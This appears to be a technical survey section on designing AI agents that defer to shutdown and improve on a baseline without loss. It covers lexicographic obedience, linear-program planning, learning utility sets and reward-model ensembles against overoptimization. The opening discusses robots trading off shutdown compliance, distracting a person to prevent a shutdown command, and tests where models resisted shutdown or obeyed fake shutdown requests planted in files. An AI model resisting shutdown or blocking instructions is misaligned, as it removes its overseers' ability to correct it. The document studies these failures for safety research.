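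The size of the bonus for obeying matters as well. Suppose a robot gets 1,000 points for obeying "shut down" and 1 point for each completed task. It obeys if it has 500 tasks left, but gains more by carrying on if it has 1,001. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it, so any finite bonus fails if the value of the tasks can grow without limit.

A designer could cap the total value of all tasks at 500, and the robot would then never choose an option that made disobedience certain. But it would still accept a 10 percent risk of failing to shut down, an expected loss of 100 points, in exchange for completing 200 more tasks.

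Benavoli and colleagues conclude that obedience must be worth infinitely more than any task. They use *lexicographic* utilities, which compare options on obedience first and on tasks only to break ties. No set of utility functions can represent this goal exactly, and the same was true of the earlier rule that put avoiding disasters before cost. If the robot compares exact probabilities of obeying, it will spend all day testing its microphone to reduce the chance of missing an instruction by one in a billion. A workable version would have to ignore tiny differences in probability or apply only to instructions that have already arrived.

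The second version does not stop the robot from distracting the person so that she never says "shut down". Distracting her disobeys no instruction, so the robot's tasks break the tie in favour of doing it. The priority rule therefore has to cover interference with the instruction as well as disobedience. Neutrality directly discourages such interference whenever it has a downside for the robot.

Strict priority also makes it essential to know who is giving the instruction. In a test with no signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. Gemini had also been far more obedient than Qwen when the requests were real. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, strict priority over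 what users type. In Schlatter's experiment, however, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

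## Computing unanimous choices and learning the set

The examples so far used a few options with known scores. A real agent would have to calculate the scores itself and search through more plans than anyone could list. Its designer would also need a way to find out which utility functions belong in the set.

### Comparing two options

With a finite set, the agent compares two options by calculating the difference in their expected utility under each function. A set of twenty functions requires at most twenty of these calculations. The agent can stop early if the first option has higher expected utility under one function and lower under another, because the options are then unranked.

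A designer can also define the set by limits instead of a list. Suppose every utility function is a weighted sum of scores for speed, cost and privacy, with weights that add up to one, and the designer knows only that privacy deserves no more weight than speed. To test a change, the agent looks for the allowed weights under which the change does worst. This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing or minimizing one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. Standard software solves even large ones quickly.

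A change of +2 to speed, +1 to cost and −1 to privacy does worst when speed and privacy each get half the weight, but it still gains 0.5, so it passes. A change of +1, +3 and −2 loses 0.5 at the same weights, so it fails.

The worst case always occurs at a corner of the set, and this set has only three corners. But if each of 50 quantities has its own upper and lower limit, the set has 2^50 corners, which is more than a quadrillion. The linear program finds the worst corner without listing them all.

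### Planning against a baseline

Most agents choose a long series of actions, and researchers usually model this as a *Markov decision process*. The world is in one of several states, the agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each combination of state and action has a reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Each function in the utility set is then the discounted sum of a reward function over time.

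Even a process with 10 states and five actions has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, policies that never randomize. To avoid comparing them one by one, the agent can describe each policy by its *visit counts*. The count *f*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. A policy's score on reward function *r*ᵢ is then the sum of *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) × *f*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, which is linear in the counts.

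Let *b*(*s*, *a*) be the visit counts of the baseline, which is the default policy that defines the status quo. The following linear program finds the policy with the largest worst-case gain over it:

maximize *z*, subject to

Σ *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) [*f*(*s*, *a*) − *b*(*s*, *a*)] ≥ *z* for every function *i*,

Σ *f*(*t*, *a*) = μ(*t*) + γ Σ *P*(*t* | *s*, *a*) *f*(*s*, *a*) for every state *t*,

*f*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

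Here μ(*t*) is the probability of starting in state *t*, and *P*(*t* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of moving to *t* from state *s* after action *a*. The second condition ensures that every visit to a state comes from starting there or moving there from a previously visited state. To recover the policy, the agent divides each action's count in a state by the total count for that state.

The result can't be worse than the baseline on any function in the set. The baseline is one of the candidates and has zero gain over itself on every function, so the best *z* is at least zero. If *z* is positive, the result is better than the baseline on every function.

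If *z* is zero, some policy might still raise one score without lowering the others. A second linear program checks for this by maximizing the sum of the gains while keeping each gain at or above *z*. If that sum is also zero, no policy is unanimously better than the baseline, so the inertia rule keeps the baseline. The functions' units affect which improvement is chosen, but not the guarantee against losses.

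### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot chooses a route every hour and has two reward functions, *u* and *v*.

| Route | *u* per hour | *v* per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (baseline) | 2 | 1 |
| Fast | 3 | 1 |
| Quiet | 2 | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the visit counts add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the baseline scores 20 on *u* and 10 on *v*. Each visit to the fast route adds 1 to *u*, and each visit to the quiet route adds 1 to *v*. The worst-case gain is largest when each route has a count of 5, so the robot picks between them with equal probability and scores 25 and 15. Always taking the fast route would score 30 and 10, which is also unanimously better than the baseline but has a worst-case gain of zero.

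These hourly scores come from an example that Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) use in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* to show that a planner may need to randomize to guarantee any gain. In their example, the two columns stand for two possible versions of the world. Some planners rule out randomizing. For example, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers only policies that neither randomize nor remember the past. In the delivery example, memory is nearly as good as randomizing, because a robot that alternates between the two routes has a worst-case gain of about 4.7.

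The worst-case rule can give a different answer from the linear program. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert whose route scores 100 on one reward function and 70 on another, while a second route scores 90 on both. The worst-case rule picks the second route, which Huang and colleagues consider more robust. With the expert's route as the baseline, the linear program keeps that route, because any use of the second would lower the score on the first reward function. Preferring the second route makes sense if the two scores share a unit and a low score is dangerous in itself.

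### Finding one policy or listing them all

Finding one good policy is much easier than listing every undominated one. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions. At the first, it can add 1 point to either *u* or *v*, at the second 2 points, at the third 4 points, doubling each time, without discounting. Every series of choices gives a different pair of totals, and each pair adds up to 1,048,575. A higher total on *u* therefore always means a lower total on *v*, so all 1,048,576 policies are undominated. A linear program that finds one good policy needs only about 40 visit counts.

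*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents a fast method for listing every policy that is optimal for some possible reward function, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of such policies. An agent that follows the inertia rule doesn't need the list, since it only has to find one improvement on the baseline.

### When planning becomes hard

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) studies planning when rewards are specified only by linear constraints. The method selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, measured against the best policy for each possible reward function. The algorithm starts with a few reward functions and finds a policy for them. It then searches for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy the most regret, adds them to the problem, and repeats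 until the maximum regret stops rising.

The search is slow because it has to choose the reward function and the rival policy together. This requires a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, and Regan and Boutilier could find exact solutions only for small problems. An approximation that dropped the yes-or-no requirement was much faster, with an average error well under 10 percent.

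Comparing against a fixed baseline removes this difficulty because the agent doesn't have to choose a rival. If linear constraints define the set of reward functions, finding the worst one is then a linear program, and a standard technique called duality combines it with the search for a policy. The agent can therefore plan against infinitely many reward functions by solving one linear program.

Uncertainty about transition probabilities is harder to handle, because the same policy has different visit counts in each possible world and no single list of counts determines its gain. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the best worst-case gain is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem becomes tractable if the baseline's own transitions are known exactly. Their practical algorithm assumes this, which is often nearly true because most of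 the data comes from running the baseline.

They also criticize an older safety test that accepts a new policy only if its lowest possible score is at least as high as the baseline's highest. A baseline that scores 10 in one possible world and 20 in another fails this test against itself. Comparing the two policies within each world avoids the problem.

| Problem | What is uncertain | Difficulty |
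|---|---|---|
| Compare two options | Utilities, from a finite list | One comparison per function |
| Compare two options | Utilities, within linear limits | Linear program |
| Find the best worst-case gain over a baseline | Rewards, within linear limits | Linear program |
| Find the best worst-case score | Rewards, within linear limits | Polynomial time (Huang and colleagues) |
| Find the smallest maximum regret | Rewards, within linear limits | Exact solutions only for small problems (Regan and Boutilier) |
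| Find the best worst-case gain over a baseline | Transitions | NP-hard (Petrik and colleagues) |

An earlier section recommended pairing every utility function with several forecasts to guard against bad predictions. The last row suggests that this protection can make planning much harder.

### Large neural policies

A linear program needs a variable for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a large neural network. For example, a language model that picks 1,000 words or word fragments in a row from a list of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible answers, so designers can only train such a system towards the solution.

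*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) does this for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions without trying new ones. The method trains two networks against each other. The critic is trained to find estimates of long-term reward that fit the record but make the new policy look as bad as possible relative to the policy that produced the record. The actor then improves the new policy against those estimates. Cheng and colleagues call this *relative pessimism*.

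Their guarantee has the same basis as the linear program's. If the actor copies the old policy, the difference is zero whatever the critic estimates, so the best actor can't have a negative worst-case gain. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true long-term rewards, that the actor can represent the old policy, and that training finds the best solution. With limited data, the new policy may perform slightly worse than the old one.

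They tested the method on simulated robots. The table shows four of the 24 datasets.

| Task and source of the data | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, moderately skilled policy | 44.2 | 85.6 |
| Two-legged walker, replayed training data | 14.8 | 92.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 |
| Robot hand opening a door, human demonstrations | 28.6 | 2.5 |

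On the hopper, the method beat the old policy over a wide range of settings for how closely the critic had to fit the data. But on the human demonstrations, neither it nor any other method that Cheng and colleagues compared matched the old policy. They suspect that their network couldn't represent what the people had done. An agent whose baseline is human behaviour could lose its guarantee in the same way.

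Language models have an advantage here because the baseline is often the model before further training, which the network can represent exactly. Recent work on language models uses ideas close to relative pessimism. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the worst-case score with regret. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adjusts several learned reward estimates so that each averages about zero over the answers in the training data, then rates every answer by its lowest adjusted estimate.

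Taking the minimum reward estimate for each answer separately doesn't give the linear program's guarantee. Suppose the training data contains two equally common answers. One reward estimate scores them 1 and −1, and another scores them −1 and 1, so the data averages zero under both estimates, but each answer's minimum is −1. A new answer that scores −0.5 under both estimates has a higher minimum than either answer in the data, even though it scores below the data's average under both. The method's penalty for moving away from the original model may prevent a shift toward the new answer, but the comparison with the baseline doesn't.

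After training, a designer can also check the new policy by running it and the old one on the same sample of tasks and calculating the average gain on each utility function. If gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 tasks give each average a standard error of 0.01. This check doesn't depend on how the training worked, but it covers only tasks like those in the sample, and an average can hide rare disasters.

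### How many functions does an agent need?

Each extra function adds only one condition to the linear program. A computer could handle thousands of functions, but learning them all from human answers would be difficult.

When outcomes are certain, the smallest number of utility functions that can reproduce an agent's preferences is called the *order dimension*. With four or more options, it is at most half the number of options, so ten options need at most five functions.

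Some preferences need that many utility functions. Suppose a woman is comparing five basic flats, A1 to A5, with five better ones, B1 to B5. She prefers each B flat to every A flat except the one with the same number, and she can't rank any other pair. Because she can't rank A1 and B1, some function must score A1 above B1, and the same is true of the other four same-numbered pairs.

No function can do this for two numbers at once. If one function scored A1 above B1 and A2 above B2, it would also have to score B1 at least as high as A2, and B2 at least as high as A1. A1 would then score higher than itself. She therefore needs five functions.

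Preferences over gambles need at least as many utility functions as the order dimension, and some need infinitely many even with only four prizes, as an earlier section explained.

In the online discussion of John Wentworth's 2019 argument about committees, one reader worried that the order dimension could make the idea unworkable. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so unless the order dimension grows much more slowly than the number of states, an agent could need more committee members than there are atoms.

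Another participant replied that human preferences aren't a random sample of all possible orderings. People can care only so much about small changes in the world, and they seem to value a limited number of things. They tend to care about the same categories they use to predict events, rather than contrived properties such as being green before 2030 and blue afterwards.

Structure in an agent's preferences can greatly reduce the number of utility functions needed. A world with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 states, so the general bound allows up to 524,288 functions. If the agent's only settled view is that having each feature is better than lacking it, 20 functions are enough. The second participant is probably right that human values are far from the worst case, but neither side had data on how many functions a person's values require.

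### What each answer rules out

A designer can learn a utility set by asking people to compare options. Suppose a woman is choosing a laptop, and her utility is *t* × speed + (1 − *t*) × battery life, where the designer doesn't know *t*.

| Laptop | Speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 1 |

If she prefers A to B, *t* must be above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If she also prefers C to D, *t* must be below 5/9, or about 56 percent. Each answer puts a linear constraint on the weights, so a linear program can handle the set of functions that remain.

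Demonstrations can also define a set. Huang and colleagues include every reward function on which an expert's policy scores within ε of the best possible. If the expert's policy is also the baseline, the agent can gain at most ε on any function in the set. Choosing a small ε means assuming that the expert is nearly perfect, and it leaves the agent little to improve.

Now suppose she says she cannot compare A and B. If the whole set is her goal, it must contain some values of *t* below 43 percent and some above. A stated preference would instead put every value on the same side of 43 percent. When people must always choose, a single utility function can fit any consistent answers, so we can never learn from the answers that a person has more than one. Forcing people to choose can also make them look error-prone, which gives a robot less reason to defer to them.

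Designers can easily misinterpret this answer. Regan and Boutilier ask people whether a particular reward is above some number, and suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward is very close to that number. In the laptop example, the same approach would fix *t* near 43 percent and shrink the set almost to a point. This is right if she finds the laptops equally good, but if she finds them incomparable, it removes the disagreement that a utility set should represent. The small-improvement test could tell the two cases apart, because making A slightly faster would break a tie but might not settle a hard choice.

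### Learning several utility functions at once

In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) learn several utility functions from choices that allow for incomparability. They show a person a menu of options, and she rejects any that are worse than another option on the menu, without having to say which option is better. The options she keeps are not ranked against each other.

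A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions under which similar options usually get similar scores. The method starts with a Gaussian process for each utility function and updates them to fit her choices. This gives an estimate of each function with a range of uncertainty.

The method also allows for mistakes. For a menu of two options, the probability that she chooses the first alone is

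Φ(*d*₁/σ) × Φ(*d*₂/σ) × … × Φ(*d*ₖ/σ),

where *d*ᵢ is the first option's lead on function *i*, σ measures how error-prone she is, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Reversing the signs of the leads gives the probability that she chooses only the second. Otherwise she keeps both. With two functions and σ equal to 1, the probabilities are:

| Leads on the two functions | First only | Second only | Cannot compare |
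|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 70.8% | 2.5% | 26.7% |
| +1 and −1 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If the first option leads by 1 on each of ten utility functions, the probability of choosing only that option falls to about 18 percent. Under the model, people with many utility functions would therefore miss most modest unanimous improvements.

The designer doesn't have to know the number of utility functions in advance. The method starts with one and adds more until the model stops getting better at predicting held-out choices. On data about 3D printing, the prediction score was −16,335 with one function, −186 with two, −152 with three and −160 with four, where higher is better. The method therefore selected three, the correct number, and was also right on four other datasets. Overestimating the number seems safer than underestimating it. *A tutorial on learning from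 preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that the method works well when the model has at least as many functions as the person has criteria.

Across the five datasets, the method predicted 88 to 93 percent of choices correctly. For comparison, Benavoli and colleagues turned the unranked pairs into forced choices and trained a model with one utility function. That model was 83 to 93 percent accurate when a majority of the three criteria decided each forced choice, and 74 to 84 percent accurate when a coin toss decided it. The coin-toss comparison is less informative because no model can predict random choices. On one dataset, the single-function model with majority choices did slightly better than the method, at 93 percent against 91.

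Formulas, not people, generated the choices in these tests from three measured quantities, such as the roughness and strength of a printed part. The results show that the method can recover several utility functions when they exist, but the tests didn't measure how many functions people have or how reliably people recognize incomparable options.

Scaling up is also difficult. For each utility function, the method needs a table with a row and a column for every option, so 10,000 options require 100 million entries per function. Approximations can reduce that number. An earlier neural-network method avoids the tables, but it did worse on ten test problems because it often failed to find functions that fit its training data.

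Choices among guaranteed outcomes also reveal only the order of the scores. Two people might both prefer $100 to $50 and $50 to nothing, but disagree about whether $50 is better than an even chance of $100. An agent that applies unanimity to expected utilities therefore also has to learn from comparisons that involve gambles.

### Noisy answers

If a designer treats every answer as a strict limit on the set, a single mistake can exclude the correct utility function. A person who answers 30 questions, with a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, has only about a 21 percent chance of getting them all right. In the other 79 percent of cases, strict limits exclude the person's true function, and contradictory answers may leave the set empty.

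In their later paper on AI safety, Benavoli and colleagues first use strict limits, then replace them with probabilities like those in the table. A surprising answer then makes a function less likely but doesn't eliminate it, so the designer again needs a cutoff for dropping functions.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) models the reward function as a weighted sum of features, fits the weights to people's comparisons, and keeps a *confidence set* of weights around the best fit. It then applies the worst-case rule to that set, but a designer could use the worst-case gain over a baseline instead. A larger set is more likely to contain the correct weights, but it makes unanimous approval of any action less likely.

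Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, draw a sample of likely reward functions and maximize the average result on the worst few percent of them. They solve this as a linear program and can measure results relative to a human demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach and explains how the agent can still outperform the demonstrator. The agent imitates the demonstrator where the rewards are uncertain and departs from the demonstration where it is confident that something is good or bad.

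Averaging the worst gains is looser than giving every function a veto. Suppose there are 100 sampled functions and a 5 percent cutoff, and a policy's five worst gains are −4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. These average zero, so the policy looks no worse than the demonstrator even though it loses 4 on one function. The average also requires the functions to share a unit.

### Which questions to ask

A designer may not need to learn most of the set to find a good policy. Regan and Boutilier tested this on random problems with 10 states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards. Their best method used questions about the rewards that mattered most to the current policy or to its strongest rival. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, although the ranges of possible rewards still added up to 68 percent of their original width. A method that always used questions about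 the widest range reduced the total to 16 percent but took longer to find a good policy.

In a larger problem about dividing computing resources between two servers, the better method asked about 12 percent of the 900 combinations of state and action. The simulated users in both tests always answered correctly, so the method would probably need to ask real people more questions.

An agent that follows the unanimity rule could use the same approach. When a promising plan fails the test, the linear program identifies the weights under which the plan does worst. The agent could then ask the person to compare two options that those weights rank differently from the rest of the set. Her answer might rule out those weights as mistaken, or confirm that they reflect something she cares about.

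## Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models learn scoring functions, called *reward models*, from human answers on a large scale. Some researchers train several as an *ensemble* to guard against the mistakes of any one. An ensemble is the closest thing in current practice to a utility set, so experiments on ensembles provide evidence about whether several imperfect functions are safer than one.

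### Training and using a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually build it from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, the usual method assumes that a person picks answer *y* over answer *z* with probability

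1/(1 + e^(−[*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)])),

where *r* is the score. A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

Developers can use the finished reward model without changing the language model at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. More often, developers use reinforcement learning to make the language model write high-scoring answers more often. Each answer then usually earns

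score − β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the original model),

where the second term penalizes the tuned model for drifting away from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates people's judgements. Tuning a language model to score well on it usually improves the answers for a while and then makes them worse, even though the score keeps rising. This is *overoptimization*, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as the best-known challenge in reward modelling.

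Measuring reward model overoptimization with human judges is expensive. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then tuned a language model to raise a smaller model's score and observed when the gold score began to fall. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

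A reward model learns from answers that the original language model tends to write, so its scores for very different answers are partly guesswork. Overoptimization happens because tuning changes the language model's answers and favours those that the reward model scores too high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a language model tuned on a single reward model. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The reward model had apparently learned to give long answers high scores whatever they contained.

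### How close is an ensemble to a utility set?

Like a utility set, an ensemble contains several functions that can disagree, and a designer can require them all to favour a change. But the members of a typical ensemble learn from the same comparisons and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their disagreements show where the data didn't determine what the models learned, rather than where reasonable people would make different trade-offs. Such an ensemble fits the reading of a utility set as hypotheses about one correct function. An ensemble fits the other reading, in which the whole set is the goal, only if the developer trains different members on different people's judgements or on different values.

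Reward models also score answers instead of outcomes. A score for medical advice, for example, depends both on a guess about whether the advice would work and on how much its effects would matter to the patient. Agreement among reward models can therefore be spurious in the sense described earlier.

### Mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring

Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ that *k* reward models give to the same answer:

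- *Mean*: (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ)/*k*.
- *Worst case*: the lowest of *R*₁ to *R*ₖ.
- *Uncertainty-weighted*: mean − λ × variance, where the variance measures how much the scores differ and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The mean can be too high if one member greatly overrates an answer. Worst-case scoring avoids this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, and uncertainty weighting lowers the score when the members disagree.

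They used Gao's setup with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Most of their ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. Human judges often disagree, so in some experiments they reversed 25 percent of the labels.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the researchers saw no overoptimization under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. But in one-by-one comparisons of final answers, the rules did almost equally well. With noisy labels, the mean beat single reward models 57.8 percent of the time, and the worst-case rule did so 58.3 percent of the time.

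In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small drift penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a larger penalty (β = 0.2), which also limited improvement.

Five large reward models take up a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead gave one network three output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of their scores. In tests with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, this did about as well as three separate models and much better than one. The shared network needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model. However, an error in the shared part of the network affects every head.

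Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

−*c* × log[(e^(−*R*₁/*c*) + … + e^(−*R*ₖ/*c*))/*k*].

The result approaches the mean as *c* grows and the lowest score as *c* shrinks to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives uncertainty weighting with λ = 1/(2*c*).

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2. With *c* = 0.25, the formula gives −1.6, but uncertainty weighting gives −3.92, which is lower than any model's score. A bell curve describes these scores badly because they form two separate groups. The formula gives each answer a single number and therefore ranks every pair of answers, while unanimity can leave pairs unranked, so unanimity is not a special case of the formula.

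### Worst-case scoring is not unanimity

A reward model's scores also have no natural zero. The model predicts people's choices between two answers only from the difference in their scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt fits the data equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that if each member of an ensemble has its own arbitrary offset, the lowest score among the members is meaningless.

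Suppose two reward models score a reference answer and two new answers, A and B. Training could just as well have produced a second model whose scores were all 2 points lower.

| Answer | First model | Second model | Lowest | Second model, shifted | Lowest after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Worst-case scoring picks B before the shift and A after it. So does uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5. Scoring by the mean picks B both times, because the shift lowers every answer's mean by 1.

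The shift doesn't affect unanimity either, but unanimity ranks the answers differently from the mean. A scores 1 above the reference on both models. B scores 3 above the reference on the first model and 0.5 below it on the second, so unanimity doesn't rank B against the reference. Before the shift, worst-case scoring picked B, even though the second model scored it below the reference.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset by adding a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two scores. A pair that would have scored 5 and 3 then moves towards 1 and −1. This makes the lowest score meaningful, but that score still doesn't compare an answer with the reference answer. Subtracting each model's score for the reference gives A gains of 1 and 1, and B gains of 3 and −0.5. The earlier rule of maximizing the worst-case gain over a baseline then picks A and gives every model a veto.

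Offsets also cancel in the earlier check that compares the old and new policies' average scores on the same tasks.

### Errors that members share

A veto helps only if at least one member of the ensemble detects the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much members differ by varying two stages of training: *pretraining*, in which a language model learns from general text, and *fine-tuning*, in which it learns from human comparisons to score answers. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

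The 25 models were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in the training data. They differed much more when choosing the best of many answers. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models picked the same one 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 percent of the time if they didn't.

The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the original language model. Each ensemble had five members of the largest size.

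| Scoring | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, lowest score | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, and using the mean score worked better than using the lowest in every case. The five models in each of Coste's ensembles shared their pretraining, so they may have been less diverse than their number suggests.

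But combining reward models pretrained from different seeds didn't stop overoptimization in reinforcement learning. The researchers tuned the assistant on the smallest reward models and scored it with a larger one. When they halved the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, the assistant's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with one reward model. It still fell, from 1.75 to 1.22, when they used the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds.

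Eisenstein and colleagues also found five bad habits that the ensembles failed to prevent. For example, about 8 percent of the assistant's training answers were lists, but after tuning about half of its replies were. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, all the reward models gave higher scores to answers that showed the habit. The researchers suggest that an ensemble can represent uncertainty about answers similar to those it learned from, but that its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on less similar ones.

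### Why a wide search finds them

Suppose each of five reward models mistakenly scores 1 percent of bad answers above a good reference. If the mistakes are independent, all five will overrate the same bad answer in only one case in ten billion. A search through 12,500 bad answers would almost certainly not find one. Now suppose the models share a flaw that makes all five overrate one bad answer in 1,000. A search through ten answers has a 1 percent chance of finding one, while a search through 12,500 will find about 12. Unanimity removes an overrated answer only if at least one model does not overrate it.

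Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate a limit for mean scoring. If *J* reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean has variance

*v* = σ² × [1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*].

When someone picks the best of *K* answers, the winner's score is too high by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, ignoring any offset shared by all the answers. The proof assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If σ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the limits are:

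| Answers searched | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.63 |
| 12,500 | 4.34 | 3.36 | 3.07 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few models. Searching 1,000 answers with an unlimited number of models allows a larger error than searching ten answers with one model.

Nobody can detect a fully shared error from the scores alone. If every model gives an answer 3 points too many, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better. Finding the mistake requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a test of whether a program runs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for averages. As an ensemble grows, tuning on its mean approaches the result of tuning on the correct reward only if the members are right on average. If they share a bias, it approaches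 the result of tuning on the biased reward instead. For unanimity, the coverage theorem also supports adding members that represent what the others miss.

Afrin and Shihab also compared scoring rules on school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. Selecting answers by the best single reward model's score gave a correct answer for 9 problems, compared with 12 for the mean of five models' scores and 13 for the lowest of the five scores. The one-problem difference between the mean and the lowest score is too small to show which rule is better.

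### Pessimism without separate reward models

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons between pairs of answers. An answer's implicit score is how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original model was. DPO can also overoptimize. The method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* splits the comparisons into parts, trains one language model on each, and gives every answer the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

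Suppose two such models assign probabilities to three possible answers, and the correction is the same for both. The first model assigns 60, 35 and 5 percent, and the second assigns 5, 35 and 60 percent. The lowest probabilities for each answer are 5, 35 and 5 percent, which rescale to about 11, 78 and 11 percent. The combined system therefore usually gives the second answer, although neither model ranks it first.

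Nobody can add up these minimums over every answer a language model might write, so the method draws an answer from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the probability from the model that produced it. In the example, this takes 2.2 draws on average. If each model put 98 percent on a different answer and 1 percent on each of the others, it would take about 33 draws, and all three answers would be equally likely, including the one that both models considered very unlikely. An agent with an inertia rule would keep a reference answer instead. Similarly, the paper suggests having the system reply that it doesn't know if it hasn't accepted an answer after a set number of draws.

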